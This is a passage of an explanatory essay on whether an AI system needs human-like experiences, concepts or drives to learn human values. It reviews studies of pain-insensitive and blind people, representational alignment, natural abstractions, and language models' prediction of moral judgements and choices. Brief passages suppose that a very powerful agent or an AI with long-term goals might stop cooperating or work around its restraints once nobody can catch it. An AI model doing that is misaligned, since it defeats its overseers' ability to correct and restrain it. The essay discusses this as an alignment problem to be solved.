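Language probably explains some of this pattern. A child who cannot feel a burn has to learn from her parents that stoves are dangerous, and she hears other people describe what hurts. The patients seem to have learned in this way which kinds of event are painful and how people in pain look. This prepared them less well to judge how painful a particular injury was when they could not see the injured person's reaction, whereas other people could draw on their own experience.

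Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron later scanned the brains of 13 patients as the patients saw signs of other people's pain. *Can we share a pain we never felt?* (2009) reports normal responses in the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, where Tania Singer and colleagues had found overlapping responses to one's own pain and a partner's. The patients had never felt pain themselves, so activity in these regions does not show that an observer is re-creating a pain she once felt.

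These patients still had most human feelings, including fear, grief and disgust, and may have used them to imagine pain, much as someone who hates liquorice can imagine enjoying it by thinking of chocolate. Their results show that a person can learn a lot about one unpleasant feeling without having had it, but not that someone with no unpleasant feelings could do the same.

Another patient, S.M., shows that a missing emotion can affect understanding indirectly. A rare disease had destroyed her amygdala, and she showed almost no fear and could not recognise it in faces. Ralph Adolphs and colleagues (2005) found that she did not look at people's eyes, where fear is easiest to see. When they told her to look there, she recognised fear normally, but the improvement did not last without reminders. She may have felt fear as a small child, before the damage was complete. But during the test she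 lacked attention to the right part of the face, and an engineer could direct a machine's attention there without giving it any fear.

### Blind people's knowledge of colour

People born blind have never experienced colour, so what they know about it shows how far language and reasoning can make up for a missing experience, although colour is not a motive. The empiricist John Locke thought that such a person might learn the names of colours without understanding them.

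In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people about the appearance of common animals. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but not about colour. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people find it the easiest of these features to put into words. Instead, they seem to have inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

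*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), a follow-up by Kim and colleagues, found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups agreed that two bananas are more likely than two cars to be the same colour, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar judgements about invented objects. Blind people had come to understand how colour works through language and reasoning, even though they lacked some of the facts.

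Similarly, a learner without cravings might understand why people who are quitting smoking avoid bars, and why they do better if nobody smokes at home, but misjudge how strongly a particular smoker wants a cigarette. That would be a serious gap in an assistant, because what it should do often depends on how much someone wants something.

None of these groups supports the strict claim that a person must have an experience to understand it in others. But the people in each group lack only some common human experiences. Someone who cannot feel pain can compare it to fear, and someone who cannot see can compare colours to sounds or textures. A mind with no feelings or senses would have nothing of its own to compare. A defender of the second step can therefore still argue that the learner must share some human experiences, even if no particular one is necessary. These studies cannot settle this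 weaker claim, because all their participants have human feelings.

### Cooperation without human emotions

The philosopher Railton argues that an agent can live by shared norms without human-like emotions. He accepts that empathy, loyalty and guilt help people enormously, but thinks agents can cooperate if they can represent each other's goals and information, control their own behaviour, and make and keep agreements. Governments, companies and universities have no feelings of their own and often have different goals from the people inside them, yet people make contracts with them and hold them to their promises.

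Railton takes a similar view of empathy. He thinks a machine could simulate someone's situation without reliving their feelings if it became good enough at inferring their inner states from their behaviour. He compares this to translating "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" from French, where a program could choose "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" over the clumsy "Where are the snows of previous years?" without feeling any nostalgia.

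Railton also doubts that moral judgements come from simple emotional reflexes. Most of his students say it would be wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers. Some psychologists attribute this judgement to an automatic revulsion at using physical force. Railton tested this with a case that involves no force, in which someone beckons to a man from a distance so that he steps in front of the trolley. Between 60 and 70 percent still said not to do it. In another version, someone waves five workers off the track, and a sixth man sees the signal, steps onto the track and dies. Between 70 and 90 percent approved of waving.

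The students also tended to say that they would trust a roommate less if he had pushed or beckoned, but not if he had waved. Railton suggests that they were asking themselves what kind of person would do that, using a general understanding of people learned from experience. He presents these informal classroom polls only as suggestive. If he is right, a machine might acquire a similar understanding by observing people. But on his account the students also imagined how they would feel afterwards, and the polls cannot show whether a machine would need to do the same.

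Companies are also an imperfect example, because people run them. The managers who foresee that customers will resent a price rise know what resentment is like. A company can keep its agreements without having feelings of its own, but this does not show that it could understand its customers if nobody who worked there had feelings either.

The strongest reply to Railton is that agreements work best between parties who can hold each other to them. Suppose a company that cares only about money could save £1 million by dumping waste in a river, but would pay £20 million if caught. It would obey the law as long as the chance of getting caught was above 5 percent. If the company became so powerful that this chance fell to one in a million, the expected penalty would be only £20. Railton thinks even superintelligent machines should see that people are worth more as partners than as servants. That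 might be true while people still had something to offer them, but machines that could do everything better by themselves would have less reason to cooperate.

Human-like emotions might not solve this problem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that the wish for approval keeps people honest only because others might catch and shame them, so it might stop working in an AI that nobody could catch. He concludes that a person's pride in being honest can survive even when there is no chance of being caught, but that an AI would develop this pride only under the right conditions.

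As another solution, Railton suggests that a machine could give weight to other people's goals for their own sake. If the company counted the harm to people living by the river as a cost of £2 million to itself, it would not dump the waste even if it could never be caught. This weight could be a number in a program, without any emotion, but it would help only if the program had identified people's goals correctly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly argues that an AI's motives need not resemble human ones, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. It acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might look for a way around such restraints.

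## Whether sharing human concepts is enough

A program that gives weight to a smoker's wish to quit has to represent what he counts as quitting. Suppose he switches to e-cigarettes. If smoking means inhaling tobacco smoke to him, he has quit, but if it means depending on nicotine, he has not. A program that classified vaping differently than he does could misjudge what he still wants, however good its reasoning.

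This suggests a weaker claim than the arguments from shared assumptions and from motivation make. On this view, a learner must sort the world into roughly the categories people use, but need not reason as people do or share their drives. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that AI systems and people must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

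### Measuring whether two minds sort things alike

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems represent the same things in the same way. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the two systems' judgements of how similar various things are. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) traces the method to Shepard, who proposed using such judgements to reconstruct people's representations.

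The invented ratings below run from 0 (unrelated) to 100 (identical). A person's ratings are above the diagonal and a model's are below it.

| | Smoke a cigarette | Buy a lighter | Throw the pack away | Buy nicotine patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke a cigarette | – | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Buy a lighter | 60 | – | 5 | 20 |
| Throw the pack away | 50 | 20 | – | 90 |
| Buy nicotine patches | 40 | 90 | 30 | – |

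The person groups the two steps towards quitting, while the model groups the two purchases. A researcher ranks the six pairs from least to most similar for each rater and calculates the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they match and near 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences in rank add up to 30, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 30)/(6 × 35), or about 0.14.

Suppose a learner finds out that buying patches is worth 90 to the smoker and smoking is worth 10. It estimates the value of any other action by averaging these two numbers, weighted by how similar the action is to buying patches and to smoking. Using the person's similarity ratings, it values throwing the pack away at 82 and buying a lighter at 26. Using the model's ratings, it gets 40 and 58, so it would buy him the lighter.

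### Learning values with human-like similarities

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested a learner of this kind on real ratings. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, honesty, loyalty and enjoyability.

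In each of 1,000 rounds, a program chose one of ten actions and received a score close to people's average rating of it. The program could try only 25 of the 50 actions, and Wynn and colleagues then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback. Its similarity ratings came from 20 language models and stayed fixed throughout. The models' correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

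Programs with more human-like similarities did better on the new actions. For morality, representational alignment correlated at 0.63 with the average score and at −0.69 with the number of bad choices, meaning actions that people rated below 50. The similarities between tried and untried actions mattered most, as the researchers had predicted from their mathematical analysis. When they measured alignment on those pairs alone, the correlation with the average score rose to 0.77.

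The results during learning were less clear. Better-aligned programs earned higher morality scores but made slightly more bad choices. Most of these choices scored just below 50, and the better-aligned programs made far fewer severely bad ones.

Alignment helped with new actions for nine of the ten qualities. The exception was an action's difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suggest depends too much on the individual. Enjoyability had the weakest positive correlation, at 0.23, although it is arguably the quality closest to what a particular person wants. The researchers also averaged everyone's ratings, so they did not test whether a program could learn one person's values.

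A control experiment replaced the human similarities with ones based on the number of characters in each description. With human similarities, the program averaged 71 for morality on new actions and made about 18 bad choices in 1,000, compared with 52 and 438 with the length-based ones. Human similarities therefore contain information that helps with moral ratings. But people may have rated theft and refusing to pay a taxi driver as similar partly because they disapprove of both. If so, the program received some human values along with the human concepts.

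This problem is more serious in the researchers' simulations. They calculated the "correct" similarities from the same scores that the program had to learn, so a perfectly aligned program already had much of the answer. To reduce alignment, they replaced some of those scores with random numbers before calculating the similarities. Performance fell, as expected, and below a certain level of alignment the program did worse than one that ignored similarity.

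Wynn and colleagues also asked nine chat models to choose actions directly. The correlation between alignment and the models' average score was only 0.10, perhaps because most of the models made almost no immoral choices and had little room to improve.

In all these experiments, the program received a score for each action it chose, so it did not have to infer anyone's values from behaviour. The results are evidence about how well a learner can generalise from labelled examples, which Armstrong and Byrnes disagreed about in their exchange over doorknobs. The results do not show how to tell which behaviour reveals what a person wants and which is a mistake.

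### Misreading someone who sees fewer options

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, consider how an observer infers what someone wants from their behaviour. They describe a man standing in a bike lane who doesn't know what a bike lane is. An observer who assumes he knows might conclude that he wants a bicycle to hit him.

In the main example, a woman wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She sees the buildings as one solid obstacle and goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the way through will think she prefers fast food.

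Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a situation a construal. Their method infers a person's construal and preferences together. Suppose an observer watches a woman make three trips, choosing each time between a bakery and a restaurant. On the first trip, the bakery is on the open street and she goes there. On the other two, it is in a courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. The observer assumes that when both places seem reachable to her, she chooses her favourite 90 percent of the time, and that when only one does, she goes to that one.

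| Her preference | Her construal | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | knows the way through | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Restaurant | knows the way through | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | sees a solid obstacle | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant | sees a solid obstacle | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

If he considers only the first two rows and starts from even odds, he becomes 90 percent sure that she prefers the restaurant. If he considers all four rows equally likely at the start, he becomes 83 percent sure that she prefers the bakery.

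The researchers ran a similar test on grid maps, where light blue squares were passages through dark blue blocks. When a simulated walker had overlooked the passages and could not reach its favourite goal without them, a program that inferred only preferences was confident but wrong about which goal the walker preferred, while one that also inferred the walker's construal was right. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70 percent identified the walker's preference in this case, and 98 or 99 percent did so in three easier cases. The researchers had told them beforehand that some walkers might not notice the passages, so the experiment does not show that people would have considered that possibility on their own.

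Ignoring someone's construal can lead to a large loss. In the worst case, the loss grows with the largest reward at stake, the size of the mismatch and γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is how much a reward tomorrow is worth relative to the same reward today. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the last factor from 90 to 9,900.

The example supports a slightly different claim from the one in the paper's title. The successful observer has a more detailed picture of the streets than the woman does, and he works out what hers leaves out. Her mistake could also be ordinary ignorance of a fact, like not knowing about a closer branch of a doughnut shop. The method still makes the normative assumption that she plans sensibly given what she sees. The researchers gave their program only two construals to choose between, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless features that people might notice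 or ignore.

### Natural abstractions

Programmers could not list all the ways that people see the world, so it would help if a non-human learner arrived at human concepts by itself. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that many kinds of learner would. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides his hypothesis into three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
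2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Many kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for example, contains a huge number of moving atoms, but someone who wants to predict how the rest of the gearbox moves needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Any mind with limited memory, human or not, has a reason to keep track of the angle and ignore the atoms.

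*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions that guarantee that one agent's concept will translate into another's. Suppose two people each watch a different thousand flips of the same bent coin. Either set is enough to estimate the coin's bias. Once someone knows the bias, seeing one set doesn't help her predict the other any better. The bias therefore meets both conditions, and the two people can expect to mean the same thing by it even if they think about coins differently. Each would still have to work out which word the other used for it.

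It is less clear that "what a person wants" is a concept of this kind. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth points out that a simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest perfectly without picking out the trees, and a simulation of every molecule in a person would predict everything he did without picking out his values. But neural networks trained to predict often represent trees simply, sometimes with a single artificial neuron. Wentworth gave about a 70 percent chance that many systems trained for prediction would represent human values simply too. He has since said that he expects the things people value to be natural abstractions, but is undecided about human values themselves.

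A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that the social sciences are an exception to the first claim. A few variables predict the speed of a sled, but researchers have found no comparable summary of a society, and human values seem to resemble societies in this respect.

Even if a short summary exists and a learner notices a lasting pattern behind the smoker's choices, Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the learner would still need a label or an assumption to identify the pattern as what he wants and not what he is failing to avoid.

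Wentworth hopes that a modest amount of training on human judgements could supply this. The judgements would have to be accurate enough to indicate people's values, but noisy enough that the system did not learn to predict the judgements themselves. He concedes that there may be no such middle ground, and gave the whole route to a well-aligned AI about a 10 percent chance of working in the short term.

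### Whether different systems converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers do not agree on what the networks are converging towards.

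Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measurements exaggerate convergence. Wider networks can look similar by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more layers to search for a good match. Gröger et al. estimated these effects by shuffling the data so that images no longer matched their captions, then counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data.

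They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a measure that compares the overall layout of two representations, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours two models share, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore agreed more about which things are most alike, but there was little evidence that they agreed more about how far apart things are.

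Researchers still dispute this conclusion. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in overall layout kept its direction, so they consider the question open. They also examined a claim in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that models agree on a larger structure, the shortest network of links that connects every item, and found that about 88 percent of the links two models shared only joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

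*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It reports that language models represent questions similarly but differ in how they get from a question to an answer. That difference alone is compatible with the view that a learner needs human concepts but not human reasoning. A stronger objection to that view is the finding that untrained models, whose settings are random, resembled each other more than trained models did. Some of the similarity must therefore come from their shared design.

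These studies also compare models with each other, and the models learned from photographs and sentences that people produced. Their agreement could come from this shared human source, so it is weak evidence about a mind that learned in some other way. Comparisons with people are less encouraging. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger image classifiers were more accurate but not consistently closer to human similarity judgements. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) found that language models matched any one person's judgements only moderately, and that none captured how much people differ from each other.

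*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that extra training brought image models of various designs much closer to human judgements. An engineer who needs a system with human concepts may therefore not have to rely on it learning them unaided. But all this evidence concerns similarities between words, sentences and images, and a system could match people on those while still misjudging what somebody wants.

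### Concepts, assumptions and drives

Someone who thinks human concepts are enough can accept much of the argument from shared assumptions. A mind that sorted actions very differently from the way people do would generalise badly from what people told it, as Wynn and colleagues' length-based program did. But someone who holds this view denies that the learner must be born with human categories or have a specialised human module for using them.

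But a learner that shares human concepts still needs normative assumptions. The economist who takes every choice as evidence of what a person wants has the same concepts as the smoker's colleagues, but a different rule for when to apply them.

On this view, human drives did shape human concepts, and people probably have a word for craving because they have cravings. But a learner can acquire the concept without having the drive. The studies of what people born blind know about colour give this claim some support.

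Sharing human concepts also does not make a system care about people. A marketing manager can agree completely with doctors about which smokers are trying to quit and still send those smokers cigarette vouchers.

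## How well language models predict choices and moral judgments

A learner that sorts actions roughly as people do may be able to predict what people will choose and which actions they will condemn. Researchers have tested this mostly on language models, which are programs trained to predict text and then, usually, to answer as assistants. These models have no bodies or inborn drives, so their success or failure bears on both arguments that learning values requires a human-like mind.

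### Ratings of right and wrong

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, an early system that Jiang and colleagues trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly from educated online workers in the United States. General-purpose models later did well without special training. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues gave 464 short scenarios from earlier psychology studies to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

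Those scenarios came from published research, so they might have been in GPT-3.5's training data. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced new versions of 72 scenarios, changing the meaning as well as the wording, for example by making an act more harmful or its victim more vulnerable. A representative sample of 727 Americans rated the old and new scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Across all 144, GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings, and GPT-5's had a correlation of 0.97. For the four models tested, the correlations were 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. Memorization may have helped a little, but it cannot explain most of the models' agreement with people.

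*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares verdicts instead of ratings. ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority of human annotators in 88 to 89 percent of cases, while the annotators agreed with each other in 88 percent. These figures don't quite show that the models do as well as people, because a majority vote cancels out individual oddities and is therefore easier to match than a single person's verdict. The models and the annotators also gave different moral grounds for their verdicts. Few researchers compare those grounds. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers and found that most tests measure only whether a model's verdicts match people's on carefully chosen scenarios.

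All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may understate what newer models can do.

### How a high correlation can hide large errors

A model's ratings can have a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings and still be badly wrong about particular cases. The ratings below are invented and use the same scale, from −4 to 4.

| Action | People's average | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
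| Rob a pensioner | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| Lie to a friend to avoid helping her move | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Smoke at a crowded bus stop | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Report a colleague for smoking in the stockroom | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Return a lost wallet | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Give a stranger a kidney | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The correlation is about 0.95. But the model's rating of the lie is two points too harsh, and its rating of the report to the manager is disapproving where people's is mildly approving. A correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so doubling all the model's ratings or adding a point to each would not change it. It also depends heavily on the extreme cases, so any system that can tell robbery from kidney donation will do fairly well on a list that contains both.

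Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared the moral judgments of two older OpenAI models with those of 940 people across 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

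Some error of this kind is unavoidable, because a different sample of people would have given slightly different averages. When Dillion and colleagues split their participants into random halves, the two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points per scenario. GPT-5's typical error was about 1 point, and the smaller Qwen-3-32B's was about 0.75. These figures weight large errors more heavily than the 0.23 does, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the error came from the models. GPT-5 also had the higher correlation, so ranking the two models by correlation would have put the one with larger errors first.

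### The same verdict with different motives

A model can also match people's judgments of whether someone acted well but differ from them on what that person wanted. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a scenario about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment he never gave. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher asked five models from 2024 and 2025 the same questions.

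The models' average ratings of the doctor's character correlated with the smaller group's at 0.90 to 0.95. Each correlation uses only four data points, one for each thing the doctor might do. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 although it rated a doctor who kept quiet (4.09) almost exactly the same as one who went to the newspaper (4.08).

The next table gives the change in average rating when the doctor reports the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

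| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a doctor who reported the fraud, but they were no more inclined to see a wish to help others and somewhat more inclined to suspect hostility. All five models rated the doctor's wish to help much higher, and their hostility ratings did not rise consistently. People who suspected hostility also rated the doctor's character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

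This is a single scenario, and Wu and Dreher did not register their analysis in advance. But it concerns what people think someone wants, which most tests of moral judgement leave out. If a woman reports the smoker for smoking in the stockroom, for example, a model like these might correctly predict that the rest of the office will approve, but miss their suspicion that she had been waiting for a chance to get back at him.

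### The results of survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare the groups' answers. For example, one group might read about the health risks of smoking and another about its cost to hospitals. Both groups then say whether they support a tobacco tax. The difference in support between the groups is the treatment effect.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024 by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 experiments from the United States, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would after seeing each message, and calculated predicted effects from its answers. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85. Human forecasters did no better, and did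 worse on some comparisons. Many of the results came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorized those.

The size and pattern of effects seem harder to predict than their order. Wu and Dreher cite a 2025 study in which Cui, Li and Zhou used language models to replicate 156 psychology and management experiments. The models often exaggerated effects, and they reproduced main effects more reliably than interactions, where one influence depends on another. For example, a model might predict that a health warning makes smokers keener to quit, but miss that it works on parents and not on teenagers.

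In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained language models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. This training brought their best model's predictions for studies not in the training data 36 percent closer to the real distribution of answers.

### Choices in psychology experiments

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) is the largest attempt to predict what people do in the laboratory. The researchers turned 160 psychology experiments into written transcripts, then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on them to predict each next choice. The transcripts, called Psych-101, contain more than ten million choices by 60,092 people in tasks such as gambling on slot machines, memorising lists and learning categories.

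When tested on people whose data were not used in its training, Centaur gave a probability of about 64 percent to the option the person picked on a typical choice. Llama without the extra training gave 56 percent, and the cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments gave 57 percent. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also predicted people's choices well when some experiments were changed. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships that search for treasure, and Centaur predicted choices in a version with magic carpets instead. It also did well when a third slot machine was added to a task that had always had two. On logic questions, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, it gave people's answers a probability of 19 percent, compared with Llama's 15 percent.

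Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving as they would. Imagine a gambler who plays the left-hand machine for 50 rounds, notices that the odds have changed, and plays the right-hand one for the next 50. The rule "he will do what he did last time" predicts 98 of his last 99 choices. But a program that started on the left and used this rule to play the game would never switch, because it would keep repeating its own last choice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur had a similar problem.

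They had Centaur play several games alone, feeding its own choices back to it. In a game where the better machine changes halfway through, some runs of Centaur never switched. Plain Llama predicted people's choices in this game less well than Centaur, but its switching was more like a person's. In a second game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not, though Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same game. In a card-sorting task that was not part of its training, Centaur made far more errors than people, and a simple model designed for the task predicted people's choices better.

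Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it did best. When they deleted the instructions from the transcripts or replaced them with an order always to answer "J", Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than the cognitive models' on all four. When they removed everything except the choices, its predictions were still better on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the answers and does not understand the instructions.

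That conclusion is stronger than the results support. A good psychologist could also predict some of a person's moves from the record of his earlier choices alone, because they reveal a lot about how he is playing. Once the record contains answers other than "J", a sensible forecaster should stop expecting him to obey the order to answer "J". But the results show that much of Centaur's advantage comes from the run of previous answers, which would be little help in predicting how someone will behave in a situation new to him.

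Other critics tested Centaur outside the conditions of ordinary experiments and found that it could recall far more digits than any person and respond at superhuman speed, according to Science (2025). *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nothing in the model imposes the basic limits of human cognition, so absurd instructions lead to wildly implausible behaviour. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that other language models came close to Centaur's accuracy on one well-known task without training on it, if they could look up a description of how the task worked.

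Centaur's simulations can still be useful for tasks similar to those it was trained on. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories found using its simulated choices can also hold for people. The task closely resembled one in the training data, and each decision was independent of the last, which avoided the weakness that Namazova and colleagues identified. The paper recommends using human participants as experiments differ more from the training data.

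### Predicting one person

An assistant usually has to serve a particular person, whose views can differ widely from the average. In *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well a model can predict individuals. They recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. A language model then read each transcript and predicted how that person would answer a long survey. Its answers matched the person's about 69 percent of the time.

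When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only about 81 percent of their answers. Park and colleagues therefore divided the simulations' raw accuracy by this figure and reported an accuracy of 0.85. The equivalent score for choices in economic games was lower, at 0.66. Simulations that used only facts such as age, sex and race, without the interviews, scored 0.71 on the survey.

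Dividing by the retest figure is a reasonable way to allow for people's inconsistency, but it makes a model look closer to perfect than it is. Suppose someone asks the smoker every Sunday whether he wants to quit, and each time he has an independent 90 percent chance of saying yes. Two of his answers will match 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 90 percent of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible in this case. A forecaster who scored 82 percent could therefore still improve, but dividing by the retest figure would give that forecaster a perfect score.

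Broad facts about a person are a weak basis for predicting their answers. In a second part of their study, Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 the age, sex, country, education, work, religion and type of home area of 16,000 respondents to an international survey about family life, and asked it to predict each person's answers to 36 questions. The correlation with the real answers was 0.28, so the predictions accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. A human stranger given the same seven facts might do no better, but the study did not test this.

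### Which people the models predict badly

Early models resembled some populations much more than others. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70.

An even older model had a similar slant when it summarised texts. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson et al., 2026) examined output from a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had received very little training to behave as an assistant. Its summaries presented Australia's gun laws as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. The model distorted United Nations documents less, perhaps because people from many cultures had already negotiated their wording.

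Later results are more mixed. In the family survey, which covered 32 countries, GPT-4.1's estimates of each country's average answers correlated at 0.60 with the real ones. This is much lower than the correlations for American moral scenarios, although the survey questions also differ less from each other than those scenarios, which include both robbery and rescue. GPT-4.1's errors were smallest for the United States, Italy and Hungary, and largest for Japan, Greece and France. Llama 3.3 did best on India and South Africa. Both models did poorly on Japan and France, so distance from the West does not fully explain their errors.

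*Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Jin and colleagues (2025) that tested language models on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The models' choices matched people's well when the researchers asked in some languages and poorly in others.

People misjudge unfamiliar groups too, so a fair test would compare a model's guesses about Japanese families with an American's guesses, as well as with what Japanese people say.

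Simulated people also vary too little. If 60 percent of smokers say they want to quit, a model that always gives the most likely answer will produce a hundred simulated smokers who all say they want to quit. In Wu and Dreher's study, between 45 and 71 percent of each model's simulated respondents answered all three questions about duty with the highest possible score. The researchers had told the models to answer as people of various ages, but an age gap of nearly 16 years never changed the average rating by more than 0.22 points.

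Models may be able to predict disagreement better than these simulations suggest. When Dillion and colleagues asked for one rating 500 times, the answers poorly matched the spread of human opinion. When they asked how many people would choose each rating, or how much people would differ, most of the models did considerably better. GPT-5's estimates of the spread correlated at 0.53 with the actual spread. However, its confidence in its own ratings was unrelated to how wrong they were (a correlation of −0.02), so a user could not have relied on it to tell which ratings to doubt.

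### Amplified biases and changes of wording

Models sometimes show a human tendency more strongly than people do. In the Moral Machine dilemmas, large models lean the same way as most people, but choose the same option almost every time where people are divided. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When a harmful act would bring a greater benefit, they preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did.

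In a further experiment, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. A model with this bias may answer "no" when the smoker's colleague asks whether she should tell his wife that he has started again, and also when she asks whether she should keep it from his wife, even though the two answers give opposite advice.

Schröder and colleagues (2025) rewrote 30 of the scenarios from the 2023 comparison, changing the meaning but keeping the wording similar, to test whether language models' ratings reflected the change. The models' ratings matched people's much less closely on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that language models do not reliably simulate human psychology.

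Dillion and colleagues replied that some of the new sentences made little sense, such as one about a person who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". They had people rate how confusing each scenario was, and Schröder's new versions were rated the most confusing. The models' errors were 1.08 points larger on those versions than on the originals. The difference fell to 0.63 after the researchers allowed for confusion, and to 0.44, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, after they also allowed for how much people disagreed. The models did almost as well on Dillion and colleagues' own, clearer rewrites as on the originals.

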